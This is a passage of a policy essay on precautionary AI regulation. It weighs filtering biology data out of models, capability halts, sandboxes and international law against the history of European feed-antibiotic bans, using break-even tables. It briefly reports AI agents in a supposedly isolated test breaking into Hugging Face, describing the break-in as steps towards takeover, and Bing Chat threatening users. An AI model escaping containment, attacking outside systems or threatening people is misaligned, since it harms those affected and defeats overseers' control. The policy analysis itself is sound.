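- One unfiltered model might help someone cause an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. At €2 million a death, the value used earlier for Danish pigs, H is €200 billion.
- Training the model costs €1 billion, so filtering costs at most €10 million in computing power. Mistakes and lost usefulness bring C to €50 million or, on a pessimistic view, €500 million.
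- Filtering prevents 10 per cent of the expected harm, or only 1 per cent if similar unfiltered models are easy to get.

| Share of the harm prevented | Break-even probability, cost €50 million | Break-even probability, cost €500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 25% |

p is the chance that someone would use this model for such an attack during the model's lifetime. Filtering is worthwhile in the most favourable case if p exceeds one in 400. In the least favourable case, p has to exceed one in four, which is far beyond what current evidence supports. The share of attacks prevented matters as much as the cost, so a rule that covered only cautious companies would achieve little. DETER's finding that a small medical dataset could undo filtering is a reason to use the lower share until someone repeats O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on larger models.

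The rule should also account for deaths that unfiltered models might prevent. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* recommends using AI to detect outbreaks early and speed up vaccine development. A developer could keep an unfiltered model and let approved laboratories use it, just as vets kept access to virginiamycin. That would preserve much of this benefit but leave a dangerous model that someone could steal.

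### Halting above a capability level

A one-year government ban on training models more capable than today's best would have some scientific basis, though a weaker one than filtering has. The break-in at Hugging Face involved some of the steps that a takeover would require, but no one has observed an AI system pursue power for itself and keep it against human resistance. A court could reasonably find that this evidence is more than "mere conjecture", but it would want to know why the danger begins just above the chosen level of capability, and nobody can currently answer that.

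The government could choose to accept very little risk, but a national halt would probably still fail on proportionality. Independent testing, a waiting period or the power to block a single dangerous model would restrict developers much less, and the government would first have to explain why these would not work. It would also have to show that a national halt was suitable for its purpose even though companies elsewhere could carry on. An international halt would meet that objection much better.

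The arithmetic looks very different from the legal analysis. If the feared outcome is the death of all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at €2 million, H is €16,000 trillion. By one estimate, further AI progress would add 1 per cent to the world economy in the year lost to the halt, so the halt would cost €1 trillion, assuming a world economy of €100 trillion. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* cites growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises economic growth tenfold or more. Raising growth from 3 to 30 per cent would add €27 trillion in a year, which gives a much higher estimate of the cost.

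| Share of the risk that the halt removes | Break-even probability, cost €1 trillion | Break-even probability, cost €27 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 6% | none: the halt never pays |

Many AI researchers would put the probability of disaster above the lower figures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. But these are opinions, and the table shows why the decision rule needs a safeguard. H is so large that almost any extinction scenario would justify almost any measure if someone gave it a probability of one in a thousand. The court's demand for scientific backing prevents this. The decision rule and the legal test agree on filtering, but the rule can favour a halt that the test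 would reject.

The result again depends on the share of the risk that a delay removes. Lifland estimates that postponing one training run at Anthropic would gain only days. A delay also has to be used to make AI safer, or it removes no risk. A halt by one company, or by one country among several, probably belongs in the bottom row, although fewer benefits would be lost because others would supply some of them. A halt by every leading developer could belong in the top row.

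Supporters of a halt reply that waiting for better evidence makes no sense if the first real failure is final. In the formula for waiting, u would then be 1, because a late ban could prevent none of the later harm. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." It expects any earlier disaster to come from a weaker AI and warns that people might draw the wrong lesson. For example, after an attack with a biological weapon, companies might argue that they must build better AI quickly for defence.

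The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this. It was a clear warning from agents far weaker than a superintelligence, but it led to an investigation and a lawsuit, not a general halt. But it also gave researchers records to study, so weaker systems can at least provide evidence about the steps towards a larger failure.

### Waiting while watching

Regulators have options between a halt and doing nothing. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) treats the choice as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how to act on an unreliable alarm. A regulator can err by blocking a harmless technology or by allowing a harmful one. It should block the technology if the expected loss from the first error is very small compared with that from the second, and allow it if the expected loss from the first is very large by comparison. In between, the best policy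 is an "amber light", which means waiting and monitoring.

If the evidence cannot distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones at all, the amber range disappears, and the regulator should block whenever wrongly blocking has the lower expected cost. This gives the same answer as the simple decision rule. Wrongly blocking costs C with probability 1 − p. Wrongly allowing costs H × s − C with probability p, because a justified ban would still have cost C. Blocking is better when

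(1 − p) × C < p × (H × s − C)

and adding p × C to both sides leaves C < p × H × s. The amber range therefore depends on evidence good enough to tell the cases apart. SCAN wanted an amber light for virginiamycin, and Europe's surveillance of resistance could have supported one.

Kaivanto suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. This keeps the possible damage small enough to stay in the amber range, but only if the sandbox contains the AI. OpenAI's agents were in a supposedly isolated test when they attacked Hugging Face. A regulator would therefore have to check the containment before relying on a trial of the most capable agents.

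### Demands for evidence as a means of delay

The best-developed case for acting early is in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that very high standards of proof lead governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. There is also no record of a new kind of harm before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

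Casper and colleagues add that industries have often called for more research to delay regulation, and they cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as examples. Something similar happened with growth promoters in the United States, where a request from Congress for more research held up restrictions for decades.

People can ask for evidence in good faith. SCAN did so over avoparcin, and named the finding that would make it reconsider. A useful test of good faith is whether those asking say what evidence would change their minds and help to produce it.

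*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. It did not examine how companies fund research or what they keep secret, so it does not challenge most of Casper and colleagues' argument.

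Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Their example of a substantive rule is a ban on a food ingredient. The European bans on growth promoters were substantive rules of this kind, and a general halt to AI development would also be a substantive rule. The argument therefore supports reporting duties for AI much more strongly than it supports copying the bans.

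Critics worry that reporting duties burden companies and gradually lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding tasks. They add that if lawmakers went further after reading the reports, the evidence would be the reason. This second point is fair, provided lawmakers also relax the duties when the evidence is reassuring. The history of "temporary" feed bans gives some reason to doubt that they would.

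California reached a similar position after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked three experts to lead a study of how to govern the technology. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It also draws on simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons because the science of evaluating AI is immature.

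Bommasani and colleagues draw on historical cases that include the early internet, consumer products and energy. They conclude from the internet that early design choices can shape a technology for a long time, and from consumer products and energy that governments should use industry's expertise but verify its safety claims independently. These cases lead them to argue for rules that produce information rather than for a ban. They recommend openness about data and testing, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. They take no position on any particular law.

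Some scholars would require a technology's promoters to show benefits that justify its spread. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of American state policy reports, presents this form of precaution as an alternative to the reports' approach. It found that they largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing AI and gave industry disproportionate weight. The Swedish Parliament applied a similar test to growth promoters and did not consider slightly cheaper pork a sufficient benefit. AI developers could point to much larger benefits, so the same test might produce a different result for AI.

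### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues go furthest, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing ...". The principle began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have since applied it to health and food. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has also held that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle, combined with the human right to life, requires governments to regulate AI before scientists agree about the danger.

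In the dispute over beef treated with hormones, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that governments may act on a minority scientific opinion from qualified sources. This ruling would help a country defend an AI limit against a trade complaint.

The claimed duty has less legal support. A trade panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some lawyers still think it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove safety, partly because developers hold most of the information. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to interpret a treaty as reversing that burden.

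A proposal to keep AI products off the market until the possible harms "are fully understood" comes close to the zero-risk standard that the court rejected in Pfizer's case. Putting the burden of proof on manufacturers also does little by itself to restrict a product, since American manufacturers bore that burden for decades while their feed antibiotics stayed on sale.

Druzin and colleagues usefully cite Cass Sunstein, whom opponents of precaution often quote. He objects to the precautionary principle but accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even then, he wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective measure, which favours testing, reporting and targeted limits before a general halt.

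### Lost benefits, rivals and the wrong target

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, arguing that if AI comes to drive most economic growth, stopping it will mean stopping most technological progress. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) objects that AI is already in wide use and that strict rules now would shut down good uses, such as scientific research, more than wasteful or malicious ones.

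*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, suggests a partial answer. It predicts that most of the economic gain will come from applying AI, with much of the value going to users rather than developers. People could therefore continue to benefit from existing models during a pause in building new ones. This argument weakens as the pause gets longer, and it fails if the best medical uses need abilities that nobody has built yet. It also does not support restricting ordinary use, which is the kind of rule *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* discusses.

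The same British study explains why acting alone is difficult. Overly strict rules in Britain could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk, while doing nothing would leave the country with few means of defence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects a stronger form of this argument, that a country that regulates loses its strategic position while others use its safety research and race ahead. It argues that this misunderstands the risk, because building a very capable AI first brings no advantage if nobody can control it. It also argues that early rules can spread, as the network of national AI safety institutes did after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

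A shared danger gives rivals less reason to race, but it does not make them stop. Denmark could give up growth promoters on its own because doing so protected Danish animals from resistance whatever other countries did. Most of the protection from an AI halt, however, depends on what everyone else does.

A further objection is that limits on models aim at the wrong thing. The American Enterprise Institute argued in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that precautionary frameworks designed for older AI do not suit language models, and that governments should regulate particular applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) is less opposed to rules about the technology itself, but would allow them only under three conditions:

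- rules that ignore the type of technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question
- the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms

Filtering biology out of open-weight models could meet all three conditions, because no one can supervise every use of a downloaded model. A threshold based only on computing power fits less well, since efficient training can produce dangerous abilities below it. Rules about applications would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a company's test, before there was any application to regulate. Preventing a repeat requires some control over how developers build and test their models.

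### Choosing the precedent

Even a close match between two cases is weak evidence about precaution in general, because people choose which cases to remember. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues for AI regulation by citing thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, and aviation, where regulation contributed to a more than thousandfold improvement in safety. Both are successes for regulation, but an opponent could choose different cases. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the popular comparison with nuclear technology is misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology. Growth promoters had one purpose, so the same warning applies to comparing AI with them.

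The European Environment Agency's collection of cases, which includes growth promoters, has this bias too. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the collection's cases are "false negatives", where people ignored early warnings that proved right. The agency admitted that its first volume, published in 2001, lacked cases of unnecessary precaution. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors had looked for such cases but found none strong enough to include.

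Suppose governments impose 100 precautionary limits and 20 of them prevent real harm. If historians write about half of the useful limits but only 5 per cent of the useless ones, they will describe ten successes and four mistakes. A reader relying on these histories would conclude that precaution works 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

Unnecessary limits are easy to overlook because a banned product produces no further evidence that it was safe. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner identified 88 alleged cases of unnecessary regulation through a literature search and interviews with experts, and judged few of them authentic. This is some evidence that critics exaggerate the problem, but the count excludes mistakes that nobody discovered.

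Canada's ban on saccharin is a clear example of a precaution that scientists later judged mistaken. The country banned the sweetener as a food additive in 1977 after large doses caused bladder tumours in rats. The experiment was sound, but researchers eventually found that the tumours arose through a process in the rats' urine that does not occur in people. Canada allowed saccharin in food again in 2014, 37 years after the ban.
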